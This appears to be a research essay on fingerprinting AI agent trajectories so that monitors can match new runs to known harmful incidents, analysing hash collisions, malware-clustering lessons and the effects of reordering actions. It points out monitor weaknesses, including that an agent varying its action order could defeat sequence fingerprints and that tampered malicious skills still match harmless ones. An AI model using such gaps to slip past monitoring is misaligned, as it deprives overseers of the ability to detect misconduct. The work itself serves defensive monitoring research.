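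However, misbehaviour was common in these tests. It made up 1.1% of the actions in the ImpossibleBench set, so someone reading actions at random would find a case after about 91. Zhong and colleagues warn that misconduct in only a few trajectories may not form a visible cluster, and seven runs among 481 million would be far rarer than anything they tested.

The third view also relies on the reader to recognise harm. Claude Opus 4.6 called it routine when an agent looked up the answer in the version history, and changed its verdict only after reading a report of the problem. Giving a judge examples of known cheating doesn't always help. Six examples from Hodoscope improved two weaker models, but the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58% at a false positive rate of 5%.

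A finding in one group can also guide a search of the others. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), some AI agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns, which other agents then test against every trace in the collection. A language model compared the resulting reports with reports from four statistical methods, including clustering, and the statistical reports won none of 48 comparisons. The study measures how well the reports help developers fix agents, so it provides little evidence about detecting harm. But after finding one harmful trajectory in a sample, a safety team could use the same procedure to search for the same conduct in every group, including those it had set aside as routine.

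## How often unrelated trajectories share a fingerprint

A reviewer who reads only two trajectories from a group assumes that the rest are similar. That assumption is wrong if the group contains a collision, a match between trajectories that don't belong together. Some collisions happen when hashing gives two different inputs the same code by chance. Others come from the abstraction step before hashing, which may remove everything that distinguished the two trajectories.

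### Chance and abstraction

Chance collisions are easy to calculate. An ideal hash of b bits gives two different inputs the same code with probability 1/2^b, and n trajectories make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so:

expected collisions ≈ n² / 2^(b+1)

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of trajectories. *Optimizing ssDeep for use at scale* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) notes that clustering 1,000 hashes involves 499,500 pairs. A million trajectories make about 500 billion. With a 64-bit hash, the chance of any collision among the million is still only about 3 in 100 million, and among the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic filtered, it would be about 0.6%. A 32-bit hash is only four bytes shorter, but it would be too short because a million trajectories would produce about 116 colliding pairs.

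A longer hash can't separate trajectories that were reduced to the same data before hashing. Suppose a monitor sorts tool calls into ten types and reduces each trajectory to the set of types it used. Only 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 sets are possible, so a million trajectories would average about 978 per fingerprint.

Even that average is a best case, because agents don't use all the sets equally often. Suppose five of the types are routine and each appears in 90% of trajectories, while the other five each appear in 10%, all independently. The most common set then contains only the five routine types, and 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of trajectories have it. Two random trajectories agree on any one type with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or 14%, which is about the same as for a fingerprint with seven equally common values.

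Using pairs of actions instead gives 100 possible features and up to about 10^30 possible sets. But counting possible fingerprints gives only a lower limit on collisions. The actual number depends on how much agents' habits overlap, which has to be measured.

*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a way to test whether an agent's behaviour has changed after an update. The method condenses a trajectory into 14 numbers, including the share of steps that used each type of action, and relies on such patterns varying little between runs. This is sensible for testing updates but a drawback for recognising misconduct, because those shares wouldn't separate the timeout repair from the run that copies out the customer table. Only the other numbers could. Two lists of decimals also rarely agree exactly, so the operator has to set a threshold for how close counts as a match, and that choice partly determines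 the collision rate. Similarity hashes for files, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly, also depend on such a threshold.

### How TLSH and ssdeep compare files

TLSH, the method that Carbon Filter applies to command lines, slides a five-byte window along the input. At each position, it takes six of the ten possible three-byte combinations and hashes each into one of 128 buckets (Tan, 2021, *BCD*). It counts how often each bucket comes up, then replaces each count with a value from 0 to 3 according to its quartile. These 128 values form the body of the digest, and a short header holds a checksum, the input's length and two ratios that describe the spread of the counts. The digest has the same length for any input.

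TLSH compares two digests by adding up their differences. Bucket values one or two steps apart add 1 or 2 to the distance, and values three steps apart add 6. Differences in the header add more. A distance of 0 means the digests are the same, and a common cutoff for a match is 30, according to *If at first you don’t succeed, trie, trie again* (Gonzalez, 2025).

Because of the jump from 2 to 6, a bucket that goes from the lowest quarter to the highest adds 6 to the distance, but if a third file has a value in between, the two smaller steps add only 1 + 2 = 3. Two files that are each within 30 of a third can therefore have digest bodies up to 120 apart, while a true metric would allow at most 60. The TLSH project's technical overview (2021) describes the distance as a true metric, but Gonzalez proved with the proof checker Lean that it isn't one. So if a monitor stores one central fingerprint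 for each group, two trajectories close to the centre may not be close to each other.

ssdeep, an older method, cuts the input into segments. It computes a running hash over the last seven bytes and starts a new segment wherever that hash meets a set condition, so the content itself decides where the boundaries fall. ssdeep then reduces each segment to six bits, which it writes as one character, and joins the characters into a signature of at most 32 to 64. The similarity score, from 0 to 100, depends on how many edits turn one signature into the other. An unrelated segment has a 1 in 64 chance of getting the same character, so one shared character means little. ssdeep can only compare inputs that it has cut up at the same scale, which means that files of very different sizes never match.

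Both methods are designed for a reasonable amount of data. TLSH needs at least 50 bytes, so a monitor that wrote each tool call as a one-byte symbol couldn't use it to hash the eight-call timeout repair.

### Why unrelated files match

Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025), in *Bytewise approximate matching*, calculated how far apart two random files would be. If every bucket value is equally likely, the average difference per bucket is:

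(6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 16 = 1.625

Over 128 buckets, the expected distance is 208. On the same assumption, the standard deviation is about 20, so fewer than one pair in ten million should score below 100. The measured rate was 6.43% in the test that accompanied TLSH's publication in 2013, according to Magonia's *CelesTLSH*, a security company's page that reprints the results. Almost none of those false matches can be due to chance, so the files must have had content or structure in common.

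Jakobs and colleagues found several matches between unrelated files when they compared malware with ordinary operating system files. Some files matched because they contained the same default Windows icons, which made up a large part of a small program. The Linux program ipp-usb matched various malware also written in the programming language Go, probably because Go adds its own standard code to every program. Other pairs shared standard code from Microsoft's C compiler. Oliver (2015) writes in *On Criteria for Evaluating Similarity Digest Schemes* that the harmless Linux tools "wc", which counts words, and "uniq", which removes repeated lines, can match because the same person wrote both. He concludes that shared code makes it much harder to set a threshold for a match.

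Faulty software can also cause collisions. Jakobs and colleagues found a counting error in sdhash, another similarity hash, that affected more than half of the 20,000 inputs they checked. In one test, over 0.5% of the comparisons between malware and Windows files received a perfect score of 100. High scores became much rarer after they fixed it. They don't know how many earlier studies the error distorted. Anyone who builds fingerprints for agents should probably test the code on trajectories known to be unrelated before trusting its matches.

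### What malware families have in common

*Family Ties* (2025), by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, is the most detailed study of these errors. They clustered 79,993 Windows malware samples from known families 11 times, using a different feature each time. For nine of the features, samples shared a cluster only if their values were identical. For the other two, TLSH and ssdeep, the values only had to be similar enough to meet a threshold. The features describe the files rather than their behaviour, so any lesson for agents is an inference.

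The table groups the three code-signing features together. The second column of figures leaves out samples that were alone in their cluster. For the last column, the researchers put each sample built with a packaging tool into its own cluster.

| Feature | Precision | Without single-sample clusters | Packaged samples set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing (three features) | 0.991 to 0.997 | 0.911 to 0.939 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
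| ssdeep | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.991 |
| Fields in the file header | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| TLSH | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.987 |
| VirusTotal's structural hash | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.982 |
| Icon (identical) | 0.888 | 0.734 | 0.963 |
| Compiler header | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.959 |
| Import table | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.976 |
| Icon (visually similar) | 0.856 | 0.708 | 0.949 |

Features that group almost nothing can score well in the first column. The most precise code-signing feature produced 77,221 clusters, and all but 500 of them held a single sample. It is still better than its score of 0.939 in the next column suggests. Only seven of its clusters had more than one family label, and in each case the labels either gave one family two names or were wrong.

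Packaging tools caused many of the real collisions. Malware authors use packers to compress or encrypt a program, and installers or self-extracting archives to deliver several files as one. Each tool adds its own code, which can make up most of what a file hash captures. The researchers estimate that up to 45% of the mixed clusters for TLSH and ssdeep come from such tools. Nine of ssdeep's ten largest clusters were mixed. One of them contained 173 samples from 19 families, all built with a tool that turns scripts into programs.

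Fingerprints based on the import table, the list of functions a program uses from Windows libraries, fail for a related reason. Packers often hide the original table and leave a very short one. In one of the ten largest clusters, the packer Themida left only two entries. Four more of the ten had tables of one to four entries and contained the output of several different packers, which apparently produced the same short list independently.

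But unrelated programs can share a long list too. Every program built with the script tool had the same 522 entries in its import table. Excluding only the samples with fewer than ten entries raised precision from 0.873 to 0.907, while excluding all packaged samples raised it to 0.976.

Part of the larger gain is automatic, because the method puts 45% of the samples into clusters of their own, where they can't count as errors. If errors had been spread evenly, this alone would have cut the error rate for import tables from 12.7% to about 7%. The rate fell to 2.4%, so packaged samples were more likely to collide. Vitale and colleagues are still cautious about the cause. They counted a tool as a possible explanation if every sample in a mixed cluster had been built with it. By that test, installers are also a possible explanation for some collisions between signing certificates, even though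 installers don't affect those certificates.

Precision also depends on the choice of samples. TLSH clustering had a precision of 95.9% in *Family Ties*, but 99.9% on the 9,908 Windows files in van Liebergen and colleagues' VirusTotal study. Those files were apparently the Malicia collection, one of three in *Family Ties*. A single family makes up 59% of Malicia, so two files picked at random belong to the same family at least a third of the time. Most of the samples in *Family Ties* come from a collection with 670 families of equal size, where a random pair belongs together about once in 700 tries. Testing an agent monitor's fingerprints on a few common kinds of incident would similarly overstate their precision.

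Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* that import tables worked better than TLSH or ssdeep, which seems to contradict the low score for import tables. But they judged mainly by plots and by a score for how compact and well separated the clusters are. Samples from several families that share a packer's two-entry table would form a very compact cluster, so *Family Ties*, which checked the families, is the better evidence.

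### Shared scaffolds and short trajectories

A packaging tool wraps different programs in the same code, and a scaffold leads agents through the same routine on different tasks. Scaffolds therefore probably cause collisions between trajectories in much the same way, though this is an inference.

Oderinwale provides some indirect support by measuring how well a program can predict a coding agent's next action. The program was right 82% of the time for Agentless, the scaffold with a nearly fixed routine. For Moatless it was right 73% of the time, and a simple baseline reached about 65%, because the scaffold determines much of what happens. For Claude 3.5, which worked more freely, the program was right 50% of the time and the baseline about 17%. Actions that can be predicted without knowing the agent's purpose reveal little about it, but they still count towards the similarity of two trajectories.

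Suppose a scaffold's routine contributes 35 distinct pairs of actions to every trajectory. One agent repairs the timeout, which adds seven pairs, and another does an unrelated job that adds seven different ones. The Jaccard similarity is:

J = 35 / (35 + 7 + 7) = 0.71

That is above the threshold of 0.7 that Bayer and colleagues used for malware, although the two jobs have nothing in common.

Setting the packaged samples aside worked for malware, but a monitor can't do this for agents because every trajectory comes from some scaffold. It could instead remove the pairs that occur in nearly all of a scaffold's trajectories, much as Avllazagaj and colleagues discarded tokens that also appeared in benign programs. The two jobs above would then have a similarity of 0.

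However, only seven pairs would be left, and short lists also cause collisions. Yagubyan's simulated office tasks took about two or three calls each. With ten types of action, there are only 1,000 possible sequences of three calls, so in a million such trajectories, an average of at least 1,000 would share each sequence that occurred. A monitor could tell them apart by adding arguments, such as file names or the amount of data returned, but arguments vary more between runs than the choice of tools does. For very short trajectories, there may be no good compromise between telling trajectories apart and matching repeat runs, but reading them in full takes little time.

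### False matches when misconduct is rare

A worked example using TLSH error rates can show how false matches add up when nearly all trajectories are harmless. The rates are from Magonia's table, which comes from the 2013 paper by Oliver, Cheng and Chen that introduced TLSH. They apply to files, and nobody knows whether trajectories would have similar rates, so the example shows only how the arithmetic works.

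Imagine a million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful and resemble a stored incident. At a distance below 30, TLSH recognised 32.2% of related files and wrongly matched 0.002% of unrelated ones. That would give 32 true matches and 999,900 × 0.00002 = 20 false ones. Looser thresholds give these results:

| Distance below | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
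| 30 | 32 | 20 | 62% |
| 40 | 50 | 700 | 7% |
| 50 | 65 | 5,200 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 95 | 64,300 | 0.15% |

Moving the threshold from 30 to 50 doubles the number of harmful trajectories found, but multiplies the false matches by 260. A team with time to read a few hundred trajectories would have to keep the threshold below 40 and would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

The table assumes that the monitor stores a single fingerprint. If the published rates apply to each pair of files, as seems likely, every further fingerprint adds its own false matches. *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests* (Oliver, Forman and Cheng), which appeared a year after the original paper and shares two authors with it, counts errors by pair in another test. It reports 29 false matches among 414,505 combinations, which is exactly the number of pairs in its set of 911 spam images.

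If a harmless trajectory has probability p of matching any one stored fingerprint, and the matches are independent, the chance that it matches at least one of L fingerprints is:

P(false match) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

Among the same million trajectories, the number of harmless ones with a false match would then be:

| Stored fingerprints | Distance below 30 | Distance below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,200 |
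| 10 | 200 | 50,800 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 406,000 |
| 1,000 | 19,800 | 994,000 |

At the looser threshold, a library of 1,000 incidents would match almost every trajectory. The real match rates would probably be lower, because stored incidents resemble one another, so a harmless trajectory that matches one is likely to match others.

Magonia's use of fingerprints also suggests that these figures are too pessimistic. It compares programs with more than 100,000 stored hashes and by default raises an alert at a distance of 50 or less. With an error rate of 0.52% per pair, the average harmless program would match about 520 stored hashes, making the product useless. The programs that Magonia checks must collide less often than the files in the 2013 test, or a few programs must account for most of the collisions. Even so, Magonia recommends treating a match as one piece of evidence in a suspicious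 chain of events, not as a verdict.

A larger library can be worthwhile if the extra fingerprints come from repeated runs of the same incident. With three stored runs and a threshold of 30, a related trajectory would have a 1 − 0.678³ = 69% chance of matching at least one, and the monitor would produce about 60 false matches. With one stored run and a threshold of 50, it would find slightly fewer harmful trajectories (65 of the 100) and produce 5,200 false matches. The calculation again assumes that matches are independent, but a trajectory that is far from one run is often far from the others. Even so, the difference in false matches is so large that storing more runs still looks like a better way to raise recall than loosening the threshold.

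Error rates also depend on the material. At a TLSH distance below 100, the false positive rate was 0.007% for the spam images and 6.43% for the files in the 2013 test. Tan measured 10.1% when comparing functions from versions of the Mirai botnet built for different processors. The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest, so there is no sensible way to choose one for agents.

Tan's experiment also shows the base-rate problem in real data. Of 893,116 pairs of functions, only 3,473 had the same name and so counted as related. Based on the reported rates, about 780 related pairs and 890 false matches had a distance below 30, while about 1,120 related pairs and 7,100 false matches had a distance below 50. Some of the false matches may be functions that do the same thing under different names.

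The type of hash also mattered. At a false positive rate of 0.8%, TLSH and ssdeep each recognised about 32% of the related pairs, while MinHash, which Bayer and colleagues used, recognised 46%. MinHash compares sets of features, as an n-gram fingerprint would, which is a modest reason to prefer it for trajectories.

### The nearest measurement for agents

A brief search of the research literature turned up no measured collision rate for agent trajectories. The closest figure concerns agent skills, which are packages of instructions, code and tool declarations that an agent can load to learn a new task. Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, fingerprinted each of the three parts separately. They turn a part into an embedding, then record 320 bits, each of which shows on which side of a random plane the embedding lies. The similarity of two parts is the share of bits that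 agree. If c is the cosine between the two embeddings, the expected similarity is:

E(similarity) = 1 − arccos(c)/π

Two embeddings at right angles would have a similarity score of 0.5. Unrelated skills in the study share a lot of vocabulary, so their average cosine was 0.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.68. As with TLSH, unrelated items are much closer together than random data would be. The random planes used for hashing typically shift a score by only about 0.02, so collisions at the threshold of 0.85 would come almost entirely from the embeddings.

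The researchers then compared 502 harmless skills by different authors, which made 125,678 pairs. The method flagged 11 pairs as copies, or 0.01%, and all 11 were real cases of reuse. At a looser threshold of 0.80, it flagged 0.10% of pairs. These results are encouraging, but unrelated trajectories could easily match more often, because skills are documents with distinct purposes and a lot of text, whereas a company's trajectories may come from one model doing similar work in one scaffold.

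The same study also found malicious skills that matched harmless ones, the kind of collision that matters most for safety. Of 360 malicious skills that attack programs had made by tampering with harmless ones, 335 closely matched a harmless skill. In 252 of the 262 cases that the researchers could pair with the original, the attack had changed the instructions, and all 252 changed versions still scored above 0.85 against the original. For one of the two attack programs, the change was the line that told the agent to run the harmful code. Of 44 malicious skills found in actual use, only three resembled a harmless one, so the problem may be rarer outside such tests. A trajectory with one harmful action in an otherwise normal job would resemble the tampered skills.

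The collision rate for trajectories could be measured with a fairly small sample. If a test of n unrelated pairs produces no matches, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three million pairs with no matches would therefore show that the rate is below one in a million, and about 2,450 trajectories make that many pairs. In practice the test would need somewhat more trajectories, because each one appears in many pairs and the results aren't independent. Even at a rate of one in a million, Anthropic would get about 3,400 false matches if it compared its 481 million transcripts with the seven runs from its known incidents.

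## What reordering the actions does to a fingerprint

Reordering causes the opposite error to a collision, because two runs that do the same work in a different order can get different fingerprints.

### One swap in the timeout repair

Suppose a second agent makes the same eight calls as in the timeout repair but reads the configuration file before the log. Neither read changes anything or uses the other's result, so the repair is the same. With each call written as its number in the original list, the two runs are:

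1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8

1 2 4 3 5 6 7 8

Swapping actions 3 and 4 leaves the set of actions unchanged but completely changes a cryptographic hash of the list. The swap removes the pairs 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 and creates three new ones. The two runs then share four of ten distinct pairs, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 0.4. Each run has six triples, but only the last two are the same in both, so the runs share two of ten distinct triples and J = 0.2.

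Other changes to the eight calls give these similarities:

| Change | Set of actions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration read before the log | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tests run before the edit | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Database query skipped | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Customer table copied out by the same calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For pairs and triples, this ranking is nearly the reverse of what a monitor needs. The theft looks identical to the repair, while the harmless swap looks less like the repair than a run with a missing step does. Pairs also give the harmless swap the same score as a run in which the agent runs the tests before the edit and so never tests its change.

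The swap would usually make the search step fail as well. With the hashing settings Bayer and colleagues chose for malware, two trajectories with a similarity of 0.4 have less than a 1% chance of becoming a candidate pair, so the program would probably never compare them.

Longer trajectories suffer less. A trajectory of n different calls contains n − k + 1 runs of k consecutive calls. Swapping two neighbours changes k + 1 of those runs, provided that k is at least 2 and the swap isn't too close to either end. The similarity is then:

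J = (n − 2k) / (n + 2)

After one swap, the similarity on triples is (n − 6)/(n + 2) for a trajectory of n calls, so the trajectory needs at least 25 calls to stay above 0.7. On pairs, the similarity reaches 0.7 at 18 calls. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports that tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, take about 20 turns of tool calls on average. With one call per turn, a single swap would leave a similarity of 0.73 on pairs and 0.64 on triples. Two swaps in different parts of the trajectory would leave 0.52 on pairs and 0.38 on triples.

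### How file hashes react to small changes

Similarity hashes for files differ widely in how they handle reordering. In *Beyond Precision and Recall*, Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2018) randomly swapped instructions in a copy of ssh-client, a program with over 150,000 machine instructions. After ten swaps, the average similarity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 38 for sdhash and 0 for ssdeep, while TLSH was hardly affected.

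In some trials, inserting two instructions that do nothing reduced the similarity to zero. The extra bytes overflowed the padding after the code and moved the data stored behind it, so every reference to that data had to change. This altered eight sections of the file. When the researchers added enough padding to keep the data in place, all four hashes in the study matched the two files again.

A single change could spread through an agent's log in a similar way, though this is an inference. If an early call creates a folder with a random name, that name appears in every later call that uses the folder. Placeholders like those in Bayer's profiles would prevent this.

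TLSH is robust to swaps because it counts short runs of bytes and ignores where in the file they occur. Suppose a monitor wrote the eight calls as lines of 40 characters each. The text would contain 316 windows of five characters, and swapping two neighbouring lines would change at most 12 of them. The swap would therefore barely change the digest, but nearly all of the digest would come from the wording of the calls, including arguments that vary between runs.

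Pagani and colleagues also made four variants of each of two malware programs, Mirai and Grum, by changing the source code, for example by adding a function or using a new server address. ssdeep gave all eight variants a similarity of 0 to the original, while TLSH gave them between 84 and 99. The TLSH scores look better than they are because the researchers converted a TLSH distance x to a score of (300 − x)/3. A score of 84 is a distance of 48, and two random files, at an expected distance of 208, would score about 31. At the common distance cutoff of 30, TLSH would miss five of the eight variants.

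### How often agents change the order

Some agents reorder or repeat calls in most of their tasks. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared repeated runs on two kinds of simulated financial work. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction with three lookup tools: a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score. Claude Sonnet 4 did each of 50 cases three times. It used the same set of tools in all three runs of every case, but called them in the same sequence in only 22 cases (44%).

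The other task, repairing faulty data, has more tools and gave less stable results. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools in every run in 56% of cases and the same sequence in 26%, although it reached the same decision in 84%. In the first run of one case, it looked up earlier repairs twice, then consulted the reference data and referred the problem to a person. In the other two runs, it consulted the reference data first, then looked up earlier repairs three times and did not refer the problem. It reached the same decision in all three runs.

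These figures overstate pure reordering, because a repeated lookup also changes the sequence. The models are from 2025, and some others were much steadier. GPT-OSS 20B kept the same sequence across all eight runs in 92% of the transaction cases, and matching across eight runs is harder than matching across three. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer otherwise. Its answers would all match in 73% of cases with three runs but only 43% with eight.

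The obvious remedy is to ignore order. Lee did this when comparing successful and failed runs in Toolathlon, where 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, then measured the Jaccard similarity between that list and the tools used in each run. When a model both succeeded and failed at a task, the similarity was on average 0.06 higher for its successful runs. Lee reports that order-based measures added noise but were no more sensitive.

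An unordered set of tools isn't always stable either. Among successful runs by different models, the average similarity of the tool sets exceeded 0.6 on only 58% of the tasks that Lee could analyse. On the other tasks, many pairs of successful runs would fall below a threshold of 0.7 even with order ignored. Runs of a single model would probably be more similar. Beyond this ordinary variation, an agent that deliberately varied the order of its actions could make a sequence fingerprint even less reliable.

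### Keeping only the order that matters

A fingerprint can keep the whole order of calls, discard it, or keep it only where one call affects another. Mazurkiewicz (1977) developed the mathematics for the third option to study concurrent programs, which carry out several actions at once, in *Concurrent Program Schemes and their Interpretations*.

His later *Introduction to Trace Theory* explains the motivation. Researchers at the time usually represented simultaneous actions by listing them in an arbitrary order. Mazurkiewicz argues that this confuses a real choice between two actions with not knowing which of two independent actions came first. A fingerprint made of pairs or triples of actions has the same problem, because it treats a different order of independent actions as different behaviour.

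The method starts from a list of which actions depend on each other. Any two actions that are not on the list are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if one can be turned into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are independent, and a Mazurkiewicz trace is the whole class of equivalent sequences. In his example, a depends on b and on c, but b and c are independent. The sequence abbca then belongs to a class of three:

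{abbca, abcba, acbba}

The c can move past either b but not past an a.

The designer decides what counts as a dependency. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) describes dependent actions as ones that could interfere, for instance by writing to the same place in memory. For tool calls, a reasonable rule is that two calls depend on each other if one uses the other's result, or if both access the same object and at least one changes it. The symbols must then identify the object as well as the tool, because reading a log and reading a configuration file may be calls to the same tool with different arguments.

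Suppose the timeout repair has these dependencies:

- The paths of the log and the configuration file come from the directory listing.
- The query uses the time of the failures from the ticket and the name of a slow request from the log.
- The edit changes the configuration file that the agent read, and takes the new timeout from the query.
- The tests use the edited file, and the summary reports their result.

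To compare runs, a program reduces each one to a normal form, a standard way of writing that is the same for every sequence in a class. One normal form puts each call in the earliest layer that comes after everything it depends on, then sorts each layer alphabetically:

1. list a directory, open a ticket
2. read the configuration, read the log
3. query the database
4. edit the configuration
5. run the tests
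6. post a summary

The run that reads the configuration first has the same normal form, so even a cryptographic hash of these layers would match. These dependencies allow 11 possible orders for the eight calls, and all reduce to the same six layers. The least similar of the 11 shares only two pairs out of twelve with the original, a Jaccard similarity of 0.17. By contrast, the run that tests before editing has a different normal form. Its tests move up to the first layer because nothing before them has changed anything they use.

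Requiring normal forms to match exactly is too strict for most purposes, because if an agent skips the query, the edit and everything after it move up a layer. A less strict fingerprint would use the links between dependent calls as its features instead of neighbouring pairs. The example has eight such links. The harmless swap keeps them all, so J = 1. Skipping the query removes three, so J = 5/8, or 0.625, if no new link appears. Neighbouring pairs give the same score for the skipped query, so using links removes the effect of harmless reordering without making a missing step harder to detect.

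They do less well when the agent tests before editing, which leaves the repair untested. Only the link between the edit and the tests changes direction, so the two trajectories share seven of their nine distinct links and J = 0.78. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore treat the untested repair as a repeat of the tested one. As a second check, the monitor could compare exact normal forms, at least for trajectories with the same set of calls.

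### Influence without a visible link

This remedy requires knowing which calls affect each other. In a conventional program, one can find this out by following the data. With an agent, any result in the context can influence a later call, even if the call contains no part of that result.

In the timeout repair, for example, an agent that reads the log first may notice slow requests and query the database, while an agent that reads the configuration first may notice a short timeout and edit it straight away. The two reads look independent in the recorded trajectory, but their order can affect what the agent does next. Order also matters if the ticket contains text that persuades an agent to copy out the customer table. The copying call need not use any words from the ticket. If the normal form treats the two calls as independent, an investigator can't use it to find out whether the agent read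 the ticket before or after copying the table.

Lee provides some evidence of this kind of influence. After an agent called a tool outside the usual list for the task, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list than after a usual call, so the probability more than doubled. Lee attributes this to each unusual call changing the information the agent has, which makes further unusual calls more likely. That is plausible, but a difficult part of a task could also produce several unusual calls in a row without one causing the next.

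Treating every call as dependent on all the earlier ones is the cautious choice, but it leaves the fingerprint as sensitive to order as before because, as Mazurkiewicz points out, each class then contains a single sequence. At the other extreme, if each action depends only on itself, the fingerprint records only how often each action occurred. Bayer's profiles are close to that extreme, since they drop order except where data flows between calls, and they drop the counts as well. A monitor based on data links lies between the two extremes, and nobody seems to have measured how much hidden influence it would miss.

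Many models can request several tool calls at once, before seeing any results. No call in such a batch can depend on another's result, so a monitor can safely ignore the order of the calls unless they change the same object. The log must record which calls were in the same batch, since otherwise they look like consecutive steps.

Procedural rules also create dependencies that data links don't show. A company may require its agent to check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, even if the refund call uses nothing from the check. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow procedures, keeps all calls in a strict order so it can check such rules. A monitor that uses normal forms could instead add "check identity" and "issue refund" to its list of dependent actions, which would preserve their order even when no data links them. This works only for rules that someone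 has written down.

Training may affect how much agents reorder their calls. *TIER* (2026) describes a reward for training tool-using models that depends on whether the calls are valid and the answer is correct. Because different orders of independent steps earn the same reward, methods like this could make sequences less stable, although *TIER* doesn't test that.

### Building the links from real logs

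Logs seldom record which call used which result, so a program has to reconstruct the links. Wu and colleagues do this in two stages in AgentTrails. The program first collects identifying strings from each result, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers, and adds a link wherever a later call contains one of them. It records weaker matches, such as a shared search term, only as candidates. A language model then suggests corrections, and the program rejects any that would violate chronological order or refer to something not in the graph. An analyst can see which links came from an exact match and which from the model.

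In one demonstration, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. Its log listed the calls in sequence, but the graph showed that one constant was calculated from several independent quantities and then used in two separate calculations. A fingerprint shouldn't depend on the order in which the agent looked up those quantities.

AgentTrails can also combine several runs into one graph. It groups calls that have similar tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, so it can align steps that occur at different points in the logs. However, it is meant for people exploring trajectories and doesn't produce a fingerprint. Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 234 links in ten trajectories but have published no accuracy figures and haven't tested very long trajectories.

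Linking actions by matching strings may also miss side effects. In the timeout repair, the test command needn't contain anything that the edit returned. If the program finds no link, it will treat the edit and the tests as independent and lose the order that matters most.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, take a different approach to graphs with Action Graph Similarity, which compares the habits of two models. It was designed to find out whether a developer has trained one model on another's output. The graph has a link wherever a call uses an earlier result, and also connects consecutive calls when the second uses no earlier result. The method compares three kinds of habit:

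- which optional tools the models use, leaving out tools that every successful model needed
- how they order neighbouring calls, such as whether they read before and after a change or retry after an error
- how they reuse results, including the longest chain of linked calls

To find the links, a program looks for matching strings and a language model judges whether each match is real. The researchers checked 50 of the links the model accepted, and 96% were correct. This shows that few of the accepted links are false, but it doesn't measure how many real links the method misses.

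They tested the measure by training a small model on 200 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how the small model's similarity changed, both to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training.

| Measure | Change towards Claude | Change towards DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Order of neighbouring calls | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Reuse of results | +0.27 | +0.16 |
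| Graph edit distance | +0.23 | +0.20 |

Graph edit distance, a general-purpose count of the changes needed to turn one graph into another, rose almost equally for both, so the rise seems to reflect a general improvement in the small model's tool use. The order of neighbouring calls distinguished the teacher from the other model better than the reuse of results did, with a gap of 0.22 versus 0.11. This is some evidence that order reflects a model's habits, though it comes from a single trained model.

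The length of the longest chain dominates the score for reusing results, a flaw that would matter in a fingerprint. The score is the cosine between two lists, each containing two rates between 0 and 1 and the length of the longest chain. A trajectory with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and a chain of three links would score 0.999 against one with rates of 0.9 and 0.6 and a chain of six. This may be why most of the 18 models in the study scored over 85% on reuse. Someone adapting the method would need to put the three numbers on a common scale first.

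Order was also more informative on tasks that the models failed. For three pairs of models, the order scores were between 0.89 and 0.91 on tasks that both models completed, and between 0.58 and 0.83 on tasks that both failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that successful runs follow similar paths, while models recover from errors differently. A monitor that ignores order might therefore lose little information on routine runs but more on runs with errors, which are the most important to examine.

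### What a monitor loses by ignoring order

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, appears at first to provide strong evidence that order matters. The goal was to recognise faulty trajectories. The simplest approach turned each step into an embedding and averaged them:

v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The average of a trajectory's steps is the same whatever their order. Averaging also dilutes unusual steps, since adding one strange step to a trajectory of nine moves the average only a tenth of the way towards that step. Three standard outlier detection methods applied to these averages had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69.

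Advani's own model reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. It learns to use those numbers to match the trajectory to a description of its task and to reconstruct the original sequence. A trajectory counts as suspicious if it fits the task badly or is hard to reconstruct. The model scored 0.88 on one set of trajectories, 0.94 on another and 0.92 overall. It also caught 86% of 3,802 faulty trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 from failed multi-agent systems. Neither of these last two sets contained normal trajectories, so these results don't measure false alarms.

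Order alone can't explain the improvement from 0.69 to 0.92, because the new model also uses information about the task, which the averaging methods didn't. An intermediate version that matched trajectories to tasks but, according to Advani, ignored the structure of the sequence reached about 0.82. In a separate test, the full model scored 0.75 when trained only to reconstruct sequences, with no matching to tasks. Comparing that score with the best averaging method's suggests that order contributes perhaps 0.06, but this estimate is rough because the two scores come from different data and embeddings.

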